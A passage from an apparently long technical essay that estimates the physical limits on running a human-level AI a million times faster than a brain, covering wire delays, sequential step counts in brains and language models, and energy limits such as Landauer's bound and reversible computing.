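| Speed-up factor | Time to cross the machine | Largest width with copper | Largest width with light |
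|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17–33 microseconds | 2.5–5 km | 5–10 km |
| 10,000 | 1.7–3.3 microseconds | 250–500 m | 500–1,000 m |
| 1,000,000 | 17–33 nanoseconds | 2.5–5 m | 5–10 m |
| 10,000,000 | 1.7–3.3 nanoseconds | 25–50 cm | 50–100 cm |

A machine with a speed-up of 10,000 could fill a large data centre, but one with a speed-up of a million has to fit into a room. A cube of stacked silicon holding 10¹⁵ multipliers would be six metres on each side. Light in a vacuum would cross that distance in 20 nanoseconds, which is fast enough, but a signal in copper would take 40, which is too slow. Light in ordinary glass fibre is about a third slower than in a vacuum, so even an optical version would have little time to spare.

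These widths are upper limits because they allow only for the signal's travel time. A machine also needs time to send, route and receive each signal. If that took 10 nanoseconds, the largest width with copper at a million-fold speed-up would fall to between 1 and 3.5 metres.

Regions that are close together in the brain would have to be fairly close together in the machine. Signals between neighbouring folds move at 2 to 3 metres per second, so two areas one centimetre apart in the brain could be at most 50 to 75 centimetres apart in a machine with copper wiring.

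The formula assumes that the machine copies the brain's pattern of communication. A design that sent fewer signals over long distances could be larger, but distance would still limit it, as the computer scientist David Fisher showed in 1988. Suppose a machine consists of many small units, and in each step a signal can reach only the neighbouring units. After t steps in three dimensions, a signal can have reached about t³ units. Each has performed at most t operations, so at most about t⁴ operations can have contributed to one result.

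A job of T operations therefore takes at least about the fourth root of T steps, even with unlimited hardware, and at least about the cube root on a flat chip. A trillion operations need at least about 1,000 steps in three dimensions and 10,000 on a flat chip. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing, although it ignores constant factors and so is only a rough guide for any particular machine. Stacking chips helps because a job that needs t steps on a flat chip needs about t^(3/4) in a solid block.

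### Why wires on a chip are slow

Most signals on a chip travel far more slowly than light. One tick of a 5 GHz clock lasts 200 picoseconds, and light travels six centimetres in that time. The largest chip that manufacturers can print in one piece measures 33 by 26 millimetres, so a wire along two edges between opposite corners is also about six centimetres long. A signal moving at the speed of light would cross that wire in about one tick, but real signals take several.

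This happens because the wires are thin. To change the voltage at the far end, a gate has to push charge through the wire's resistance until the whole wire is charged. The delay is roughly 0.4 × R × C, where R is the wire's total resistance and C its total capacitance. Both are proportional to length, so a wire ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to respond.

As a rough example, take a resistance of 100 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, plausible values for the thinnest copper wires on a modern chip:

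| Length of wire | Delay in the wire | Time for light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 0.8 picoseconds | 0.03 picoseconds |
| 100 micrometres | 80 picoseconds | 0.3 picoseconds |
| 1 millimetre | 8,000 picoseconds | 3.3 picoseconds |

Shrinking a chip makes wire delay worse. A thinner wire has more resistance, and making it taller or wider to compensate adds capacitance with the wires beside it. IRDS (2020), the industry's technology roadmap, reports that resistance now rises exponentially as copper wires shrink. One reason is that electrons scatter off the surfaces of the wire and the boundaries between its crystals. The copper also needs a lining to keep it in place, and since the lining can't shrink as fast as the wire, it takes up a growing share of the width. Wires overtook gates as the main source of delay in about 2000.

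Designers reduce the delay in long wires in two ways. They reserve thick, fast wires in the upper layers of the chip for long distances, but only a limited number fit. They also break long wires into short pieces with repeaters, which are gates that only restore the signal. The delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length rather than to its square. In 2014, repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips.

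With a repeater every 20 micrometres, the thin wire in the example could carry signals at about 3 million metres per second at best, or 1 percent of the speed of light. That is a million times the speed of the slower long-distance signals in the cortex. A machine wired entirely this way could run a million times faster than the brain only if it were no larger than the brain. A larger machine would need thick wires or light for its long connections to match that speedup.

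Wires explain only part of the delay in today's chips. The A100 takes at least 140 nanoseconds to read its second-level cache. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, a signal could travel from one corner of the largest printable chip to the opposite corner and back in 40 nanoseconds. The circuits that find the data, queue the requests and return the result account for the remaining 100 nanoseconds or more.

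## How many steps must happen one after another

Gates and wires limit how short one step can be, but the time a whole thought takes also depends on how many steps must happen one after another. Suppose a computation consists of a million operations of one nanosecond each, and the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it is 1,000 operations long. A single circuit would need a millisecond to do them all, while a thousand circuits could finish in one to two microseconds. Even a million circuits would need at least one microsecond, because the chain still has to run in order.

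With enough hardware, the shortest possible time is the number of sequential steps multiplied by the time per step, however much total work there is. But a computer with too few parts is slow even if each part is fast. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a computer running one instruction at a time completes only a few billion a second when its data are scattered around its memory. At three billion a second, it would need nearly four days for the 10¹⁵ operations that a brain may perform in one second.

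### Amdahl's law

A standard formula shows how much a computation gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time, the other 25 percent would remain, so the program could run at most four times faster.

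The law goes back to Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM who doubted that machines with many processors would achieve much. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed then were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and seemed sequential. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. On those figures, parallel processors could make a program only five to seven times faster.

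In a note to a 2007 reprint, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that larger problems often have a much smaller sequential share, so many processors can work on them efficiently. That helps throughput, but not someone waiting for one particular argument to finish.

If 0.1 percent of the thinking stayed at human pace, the whole could be at most 1,000 times faster. A million-fold speed-up would therefore require every delay for memory, communication and software to shrink along with the time spent on arithmetic.

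### About a hundred steps in the brain

Bostrom and Cannell both use the estimate that a quick thought takes about a hundred steps, which is associated with the computer scientist Jerome Feldman. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues call it the hundred-step rule in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so at 5 milliseconds per step there is time for 100 steps. With steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds, the count is between 50 and 500. The best AI programs of 1987 needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

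In *The Architecture of Mind*, the psychologist David Rumelhart combined this rule with the fact that the brain's parts are a million times slower than a computer's. He concluded that the brain can perform complex tasks in a second only by using very many of those parts at once.

The rule means that an algorithm good enough for quick human judgements can be very short. A machine could also use a longer one, as one commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* pointed out, because faster operations leave time for more of them. At one nanosecond per step, a program could take 5 million steps in a row and finish a half-second task in 5 milliseconds, still 100 times faster than a person.

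Feldman and colleagues saw a different obstacle to copying the brain, the limited number of connections on a chip. They agreed that electronic parts switch a million times faster than neurons. But a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while an output on the chips of the time rarely fed even six inputs.

Vision may need far fewer than a hundred steps. In *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, VanRullen (2008) counts up to 10 synaptic stages between a monkey's retina and the high-level visual areas that respond to particular objects. Signals reach those areas in about 100 milliseconds, or roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds per stage. Most neurons have time for only one spike before the next stage has to respond.

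One of VanRullen's experiments tested whether this first wave of spikes is enough to trigger an action. Ten volunteers had to respond to the letter P and ignore B and R. On some trials, a P appeared for 26 milliseconds, then a B or R replaced it for another 26. The volunteers consciously saw only the second letter, but for about 25 milliseconds after the earliest correct responses began, they responded as often as they did to a P alone. Their responses didn't fully match what they saw until more than 100 milliseconds later. VanRullen concludes that one pass through the visual system can support a quick response, while awareness probably needs signals travelling back from later stages to earlier ones.

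Those return signals add steps, and so does any thinking beyond recognition. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) proposes that thought consists of repeated cycles of perceiving, understanding and choosing an action, each lasting 260 to 390 milliseconds. Deliberation takes many cycles. The hundred-step rule implies a rate of 200 steps a second, at which an hour of thought contains up to 720,000 steps in a row.

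### About two hundred steps per token

Erdil counts 200 sequential steps per token for a language model with 100 layers. A person reads a token in 140 to 250 milliseconds, which is enough time for 14 to 250 neural steps at 1 to 10 milliseconds each. The model's count is therefore within the brain's range, near the top.

Two multiplications per layer is a low count because it covers only the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. Attention needs four multiplications, one after another: one prepares the token for comparison, one compares it with earlier tokens, one combines the relevant information, and one converts the result for the rest of the network. Each token therefore needs about 400 sequential multiplications if attention runs alongside the feed-forward part, since attention takes more steps, and about 600 if the two run one after the other.

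Some newer models have far fewer layers. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware design for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, which has about 120 billion weights but only 36 layers. The design divides each layer into six stages, so each token must pass through 216 stages in order. The hardware can process 216 texts at once, one in each stage, which raises throughput but doesn't produce any single text faster.

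Dividing the available time by the number of steps shows how fast each step must be for a million-fold speed-up:

| Task | Human time | Time at a million-fold speed-up | Sequential steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement, brain's algorithm | 500 ms | 500 ns | 100 | 5 ns |
| Reading one token, 100-layer model | 140–250 ms | 140–250 ns | 200 | 0.7–1.25 ns |
| Same, with attention counted in full | 140–250 ms | 140–250 ns | 400–600 | 0.2–0.6 ns |
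| Ten-minute problem, 1,000 tokens | 10 minutes | 600 µs | 200,000 | 3 ns |
| Ten-minute problem, 10,000 tokens | 10 minutes | 600 µs | 2 million | 0.3 ns |

A reasonable target is about one nanosecond per step, although the length of a model's written reasoning can change this by a factor of ten.

### Inside one matrix multiplication

Each of these steps is a matrix multiplication, which itself involves a short series of operations that must happen in order. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, hardware with enough multipliers can compute all 100 million products at once.

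Each output is the sum of 10,000 products. An adder tree adds them in pairs, which roughly halves the number of values each round, so the full sum takes 14 rounds. In general, adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Doubling the number of inputs adds only one round, so a wider layer needs much more hardware but hardly any more time.

Whether 14 rounds fit into a nanosecond depends on the circuits. As rough values for whole numbers of low precision, take 30 gate delays for a multiplier and 10 for a fast adder. The chain is then 30 + 14 × 10 = 170 gate delays long:

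| Manufacturing process | Gate delay | Multiplier | 14 adders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-nanometre | 10.9 ps | 0.33 ns | 1.53 ns | 1.85 ns |
| 12-nanometre | 3.24 ps | 0.10 ns | 0.45 ns | 0.55 ns |

The older process is too slow, but the 12-nanometre one leaves almost half a nanosecond to spare. Designers can shorten the chain further by leaving the carrying of digits, which causes much of an adder's delay, until the end. They do this with a circuit that turns three numbers into two with the same total. Reducing 10,000 numbers to two this way takes 22 rounds instead of 13, but each round takes only about four gate delays. With one ordinary addition at the end, the summing takes about 98 gate delays instead of 140.

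Floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values, are slower to add because the circuit first has to line up their digits. If each addition took 30 gate delays, the whole chain would need about 1.5 nanoseconds even in the 12-nanometre process. A machine built for speed would therefore use whole numbers wherever the network remained accurate enough with them.

Each input also has to reach 10,000 multipliers, the problem Feldman and colleagues raised. If every gate feeds four others, seven levels of gates can supply 16,384 destinations, which adds only about 23 picoseconds. Distance is a harder problem because the layer, at 20,000 transistors per multiplier, needs 2 trillion transistors, about as many as ten B200 chips. A signal in good copper wiring can travel about six centimetres in the remaining 0.43 nanoseconds, but that time also has to cover storing the results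 and applying the neuron's function.

The arithmetic for a 200-step token therefore fits the target, with little room for anything else. It doesn't fit if attention triples the number of full-sized steps, though some of attention's sums are much shorter. Comparing two tokens, for example, may involve adding only 64 products, which takes six rounds. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* inferred from the short chains in matrix multiplication that the laws of physics probably allow a million-fold speed-up of human-level thought. The gate count supports this for the arithmetic, but the commenter gave no estimate for the wires.

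### Testing the 187-layer estimate

The engineer who proposed one multiplier for every connection assumed that processing in the brain takes 187 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond reaction. At one millisecond per layer, that allows for 187 layers in sequence.

The engineer made a small subtraction error. Allowing 3.5 milliseconds for the optic nerve and 100 for the signal to reach a limb leaves 196 milliseconds, not 187. The inputs have larger errors. According to Madl and colleagues, a signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to get from the brain's motor area to a hand muscle, and simple reactions take 190 to 220 milliseconds in all. Correcting both inputs leaves 166 to 196 milliseconds, so their errors nearly cancel.

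Assuming one millisecond per layer is a much bigger error. That is the shortest gap between two spikes of a very fast neuron, but a neuron in a chain also has to gather input and reach its threshold. At VanRullen's 10 to 20 milliseconds per stage, there is time for 8 to 20 stages instead of 187.

This makes the engineer's target easier to reach. At a million times human speed, each stage would have 10 to 20 nanoseconds instead of one. If a layer takes ten clock cycles, the chip would need a clock rate of 0.5 to 1 GHz instead of the engineer's 10 GHz. Existing AI chips already run faster than 1 GHz.

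But one stage of the brain may do more than one artificial layer. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London reported in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. At that rate, 8 to 20 stages would correspond to 40 to 160 layers, which is close to the engineer's figure again. The network needed that depth mostly because of one type of receptor in the neuron's branches. When the researchers removed that receptor from the neuron model, a much shallower network was enough. We don't know whether thinking relies on all that detail.

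A simple reaction is also a poor sample of thought because it involves no long chain of reasoning. The count also leaves out signals that loop back to earlier stages. The calculation supports a large speed-up for tasks like pressing a key when a light comes on, but it is little help in estimating how many steps a hard problem takes.

### Taking fewer steps

Developers can reduce the number of sequential steps in several ways, most of which cost either quality or extra computing.

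**Fewer, wider layers.** Halving the number of layers halves the steps per token. Erdil warns that this usually makes a model worse, and cites GPT-4, which was slower per token than GPT-3.5 but better at difficult tasks. However, the newer GPT-oss 120B has 36 layers and is much more capable than GPT-3, which had 96. Each GPT-oss layer contains 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only four of them for each token. Most of the model's weights are in these experts, which sit side by side and add no sequential steps.

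**Attention and feed-forward in parallel.** In the usual design, the feed-forward part of a layer waits for attention to finish. Developers can instead run both at once by giving them the same input and adding their outputs. Erdil estimates that this cuts the number of sequential operations by about half, but the feed-forward part can't use attention's output until the next layer. When Google tested this for its PaLM model in 2022, quality fell slightly in a version with 8 billion weights but not in one with 62 billion.

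In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. The large model can check them at once because the draft already supplies the tokens that come before each one. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token, and the process starts again from there. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, any given text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so there is no loss of quality.

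If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft is k tokens long, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. Suppose the large model takes 200 steps per pass and the small one takes 20 per token. Each round then takes 280 steps, or 83 per token, which is 2.4 times fewer than the large model needs alone. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google measured speedups of two to three times in 2023, and a later method, EAGLE-3 (2025), reached 6.5 times at best. The speedup depends on how predictable the text is. With a = 0.5, even an endless draft would yield only two tokens per pass. The discarded guesses also use extra computation.

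**Diffusion language models** start with a row of blanks and fill in many at once, over a series of passes. If 1,000 tokens take 50 passes of 200 sequential steps each, the text needs 10,000 sequential steps, instead of the 200,000 needed to generate one token at a time. Inception Labs reported in 2025 that the smaller of its two Mercury coding models produced 1,109 tokens a second on H100 chips.

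A model that fills in several tokens in the same pass can't base any of them on the others. If a sentence could mention either New York or Los Angeles, a model that fills in both words at once may write "New Angeles". More passes make such clashes rarer but take longer. In a 2025 mathematical analysis, Guhao Feng and colleagues found that a fixed number of passes can be enough for text that is fluent on average, whatever its length. But the number of passes may have to grow in proportion to the length if the whole sequence must be correct, as in a chain of reasoning. In those cases, most of the speed advantage over writing one token at a time disappears.

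**Reasoning without written tokens.** A model normally reduces the result of each pass to a single token, which discards most of the information in its last layer. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta (2024) instead fed the last layer's full list of numbers back in as the next input. Each pass takes as many steps as before, so this saves time only if the model needs fewer passes, as it did in their tests on a small model. On school mathematics problems, the method used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning, but the share of correct answers fell from 43 to 34 percent. On a set of logic puzzles, it also used fewer tokens, and the share of correct answers rose from 78 to 97 percent. This reasoning is harder for people to check because it leaves no readable text.

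Even the best of these methods reduce the number of sequential steps by a factor of perhaps two to twenty. That would help a machine already close to a million-fold speed-up, but most of the gain would have to come from making each step faster.

### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

A network with a single wide middle layer can approximate any continuous function, but the width needed to replace depth can grow exponentially. One example is parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Gates that combine bits in pairs can compute the parity of 10,000 bits in 14 rounds, using 9,999 gates. A circuit with only two layers of AND and OR gates needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ gates in its first layer for n bits, or over 500 million for 30 bits.

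Artificial neurons are more powerful than AND and OR gates because they add up their inputs. Two layers are enough to compute parity with relatively few neurons. But William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can do no more in a single forward pass than a circuit with a fixed number of layers of such summing gates. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, as they do in practice.

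Most theorists believe that circuits of this kind can't solve certain problems for inputs of every length, although no one has proved it. One such problem is working out the final order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements. The obvious method goes through the list one rearrangement at a time. A quicker one combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as an adder tree combines numbers, and needs only 14 rounds for a list of 10,000. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve this whole class of problems if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A model with 100 layers therefore has enough depth for very long lists, but it may not learn the quicker method in training.

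Written reasoning gets around the limit on layers, because a model that writes 1,000 tokens takes 200,000 steps in a row. This is part of the reason reasoning models do better on hard problems, but it also makes those problems slow to solve.

Some problems may have to be solved one step after another. For example, the only known general way to find the output of a circuit with arbitrarily connected gates is to follow the signals through it level by level. Theorists suspect that no amount of parallel hardware could make this much faster for every circuit. Nobody knows how much of human reasoning is like this, but such problems slow down a brain as well as a machine. If both have to take the same 100,000 steps, the speed-up factor is the brain's time per step divided by the machine's. If a step takes the brain 5 milliseconds and the machine 5 nanoseconds, the machine is a million times faster.

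## Whether physics sets the energy price of speed

Cannell's figure of 10 megawatts for a million-fold speed-up assumes that each operation uses as much energy as it does in the brain. Engineers could lower the figure a lot if that energy use comes only from the way people build chips today, but not much if the laws of physics keep it near that level.

### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the result follows almost directly from the definition of temperature:

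1. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one state. The bit's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin).
2. Total entropy never decreases, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
3. Temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy. At temperature T, adding k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings takes kT ln 2 of heat.

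At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts.

This formula applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In general, the minimum energy is kT multiplied by the drop in entropy, as the physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). A bit that is 0 in 99 cases out of 100 has only 8 percent as much entropy, so erasing it can take as little as 8 percent as much energy.

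A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Riedel, a physicist, told Open Philanthropy that the real number is probably much lower, because most processes that produce entropy in the brain, such as cell maintenance, have nothing to do with computing.

Some laboratory devices come close to the Landauer limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. The whirlpool can sit in either of two neighbouring spots, which could represent 0 and 1. Moving it back and forth took as little energy as four times the limit per cycle. This cycle doesn't erase the bit, but they calculated that an erasure would take no more than ten times the limit.

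The experiment ran at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would cancel that advantage through the energy it used to pump the heat out to a warm room, and real refrigerators use more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that cooling considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The device was also slow. For one pair of spots, the work per cycle rose about tenfold between 300 and 100,000 cycles a second, and a chip's clock runs 10,000 times faster than the higher of those rates.

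### What a reliable bit costs

Cannell's first argument for a higher energy requirement is that the random motion of atoms can flip a bit. If an energy barrier E separates the bit's two states, the chance of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. With a barrier of 0.018 electronvolts the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. At 0.1 electronvolts it is about 2 percent, and at 1 electronvolt about 1 in 60 quadrillion. *Brain Efficiency* therefore takes 1 electronvolt, 56 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit.

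A large chip needs slightly higher barriers. If a tenth of the B200's 208 billion transistors switched on every cycle of a 2 GHz clock, barriers of 1 electronvolt would allow several hundred errors a second, and barriers of 1.5 electronvolts about one every four days. Errors become exponentially rarer as the barrier rises, so reliability alone never requires much more than an electronvolt or two.

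*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, agrees that a bit needs a high barrier but denies that its energy has to become heat. A machine could lower the barrier gradually, erase the bit, raise the barrier again and recover most of the energy, losing only 0.018 electronvolts however reliable the bit is. DaemonicSigil adds that one of Cannell's sources, a paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, gets the higher figure for the energy lost by assuming that the machine discards all of the bit's energy, and later explains that the machine doesn't have to.

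Cannell replied that every conventional computer throws that energy away. He also said that the Landauer figure holds only for an infinitely slow erasure or a useless error rate of 50 percent. DaemonicSigil accepted the energy requirement of about 1 electronvolt for current technology.

DaemonicSigil is right that a barrier's height alone doesn't generate heat. But Cannell's point about time still holds, and it matters more here because moving a barrier quickly wastes energy.

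### What a multiplication costs

The second argument is about precision. An analog device represents a number as a quantity, such as the count of charged particles that cross a membrane. This count varies randomly by roughly its square root. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, and telling them apart requires a gap between levels at least as large as the variation. This takes about 256², or 65,000, particles.

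*Brain Efficiency* estimates about 100,000 particles by a similar calculation. At 0.06 to 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one 8-bit multiplication uses 6,000 to 10,000 electronvolts, or 1 to 1.6 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

Yudkowsky doubted that synapses are anywhere near a physical limit. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he pointed out that a synapse transmits a spike by releasing about 10,000 molecules, which the cell then has to take back up. Thousands of ions also flow in through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them out again. Cannell answered that a synapse needs many particles to get a precise result, and that it also stores its weight and adjusts it as the brain learns.

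DaemonicSigil objects that a machine doesn't have to multiply in analog form. A digital multiplier takes in two 8-bit numbers, 16 bits in all. The minimum energy needed to erase all 16 afterwards is less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's lower figure. Adding the product to a running sum needn't erase anything more, because subtracting the product would restore the old sum. The same minimum therefore applies to a whole multiply-accumulate.

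Cannell called this figure nonsense because it ignores how engineers build multipliers. A real one passes its inputs through many gates, and each gate and wire uses energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors. An 8-bit one needs roughly four times as many, or 1,200. If each used 1 electronvolt to switch, a multiplication would use 1,200 electronvolts, not counting the wires. Control circuits could multiply that by ten.

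A conventional digital multiplier therefore uses about as much energy as Cannell's analog one. To get near 0.32 electronvolts, it would have to recover the energy of nearly every intermediate bit, which is physically possible but beyond ordinary chips.

### What a wire costs

Wires may matter most, since they use a large share of a chip's energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next. If each copy uses up to 1 electronvolt, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules. Careful error correction at a lower voltage might reduce this to 10. These predictions match the losses in real wires, which Cannell takes as support for the model.

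*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, because moving it doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) explains the losses in real wires without any tiles. When a gate raises the voltage at one end of a short wire that conducts well, the voltage rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. No part of the wire copies a bit from the part before it, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each nanometre.

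The loss instead comes from charging the wire and is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. A typical wire has a capacitance of 200 femtofarads per millimetre. At 1 volt, if the bit changes half the time, the loss is 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is Cannell's figure, but it depends on a voltage that engineers chose.

Chip designers choose the voltage on the wires to suit the transistors. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would already be 20 times stronger than the noise in the wire. The voltage is therefore about 700 times higher than the wire itself requires, and because the energy loss grows with the square of the voltage, the loss is about 500,000 times higher.

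Byrnes lists several ways to close the gap. Tiny converters could raise the voltage just before each transistor, or a different kind of switch could work at a millivolt. Candidates include microscopic mechanical relays, transistors that use quantum tunnelling, and magnetic switches. Researchers have demonstrated some of these in the laboratory, but Byrnes doesn't expect chipmakers to adopt any of them soon. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with little loss, but no one has a clear plan for replacing most of a chip's wiring with light.

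In reply, Cannell regretted calling the energy used by wires "fundamental". He now describes it as a trade-off between energy, size and speed, and accepts that larger signals, such as electromagnetic waves, can use much less energy per nanometre. As evidence for the trade-off, he notes that thickly insulated axons and copper wires on chips lose similar amounts of energy, although evolution and engineering produced them independently.

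Byrnes's formula already explains the copper, although the similarity is suggestive. Another commenter traced the tiles to papers about the densest possible arrangement of switches. Those papers used the tiles to estimate the energy needed to send one result to several nearby inputs, and used the ordinary capacitance formula for longer wires.

### How much better conventional chips can get

In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", which is what he nearly always means. A conventional computer in this sense is irreversible. It erases information at almost every step and turns the energy of its signals into heat. All of today's GPUs work this way, and Cannell says brains do too. He thinks the restriction is reasonable because he is arguing about AI in the near future. His 10 megawatts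 is therefore an estimate for conventional computers, not for every machine that physics allows.

Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for that family more carefully. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Symbol | Meaning | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Heat from one transistor switching | 0.2–6 electronvolts |
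| N | Transistors that switch, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 |
| C | Wire capacitance per millimetre | 20–200 femtofarads |
| L | Average length of each wire | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts |

Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules per operation, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

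The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. Cannell had guessed that GPUs were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limit, so the two estimates are fairly close.

The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) models an AI accelerator producing text and attributes 61 to 94 percent of its energy to external memory.

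### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by never discarding information. Ordinary addition discards some, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains. A circuit that replaces 2 and 2 with 4 can't run backwards, because 1 and 3 would have given the same total. A reversible adder keeps one of the inputs alongside the total, so it can recover the other.

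Landauer thought such a machine would soon fill up with leftover data. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The machine computes its answer, copies it, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing any data. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that a later version of the method makes large computations at most two or three times slower and needs only modest extra memory.

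Wolpert is not convinced, and told Open Philanthropy that anyone who reuses the machine has to erase the old input and everything stored along the way, which cancels the savings. Riedel answers this kind of objection by arguing that most interesting computations use far more intermediate memory than input and output. In a language model, for example, a token drawn from 100,000 possibilities carries about 17 bits, while a conventional forward pass through 100 billion 8-bit weights could erase more than a trillion bits.

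Avoiding erasure saves little by itself, because present chips lose thousands of times more energy in charging and discharging their circuits. A reversible chip also has to recover that energy. An ordinary gate connects a wire abruptly to the full supply voltage, and half of C × V² turns into heat as the charge rushes through the resistance. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the charge flows gently and the loss is only about

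(RC ÷ t) × C × V²

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. The supply can then draw the charge back out and use it again. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

### Why recovering energy takes time

If a chip takes twice as long to switch, each operation produces half as much heat. The chip also performs half as many operations a second, so its power use falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips could match the speed of the original on half the power. The pair would match the original's throughput, but each operation would still take twice as long.

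Making the same reversible machine twice as fast quadruples its power use, while an ordinary machine needs only twice as much power. Earley's doctoral thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), proves that this relationship holds for all reversible systems, classical or quantum. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), however, suggests that some quantum devices might lose exponentially less energy as they slow down.

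The gate count for a matrix multiplication shows what this means for a fast mind. The longest chain has about 170 gate delays, and a million-fold speed-up allows roughly a nanosecond for it. Each gate then has 5.9 picoseconds, less than two gate delays in the 12-nanometre process, which leaves no time for a gradual rise. With RC about equal to one gate delay, the formula gives these rough savings:

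| Speed-up factor | Time for the chain | Time per gate | Saving over ordinary switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 5.9 picoseconds | Almost none |
| 100,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 59 picoseconds | 9 times |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 5.9 nanoseconds | 900 times |

Ordinary transistors can't reach the last figure because they leak current even when off, and a slower step gives them more time to leak. Every design therefore has a most efficient speed, and running it slower than that wastes more energy. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, to make a design N times more efficient at its best speed, engineers have to increase the ratio of leakage time to switching time by a factor of N², and each step then takes N times longer.

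Cannell also argues that a reversible chip lets small errors build up and must use energy to remove them later, whereas an ordinary chip erases them at every step. He expects reversible machines to be larger as well, which would lengthen the wires and slow the machine further.

### Reversible chips so far

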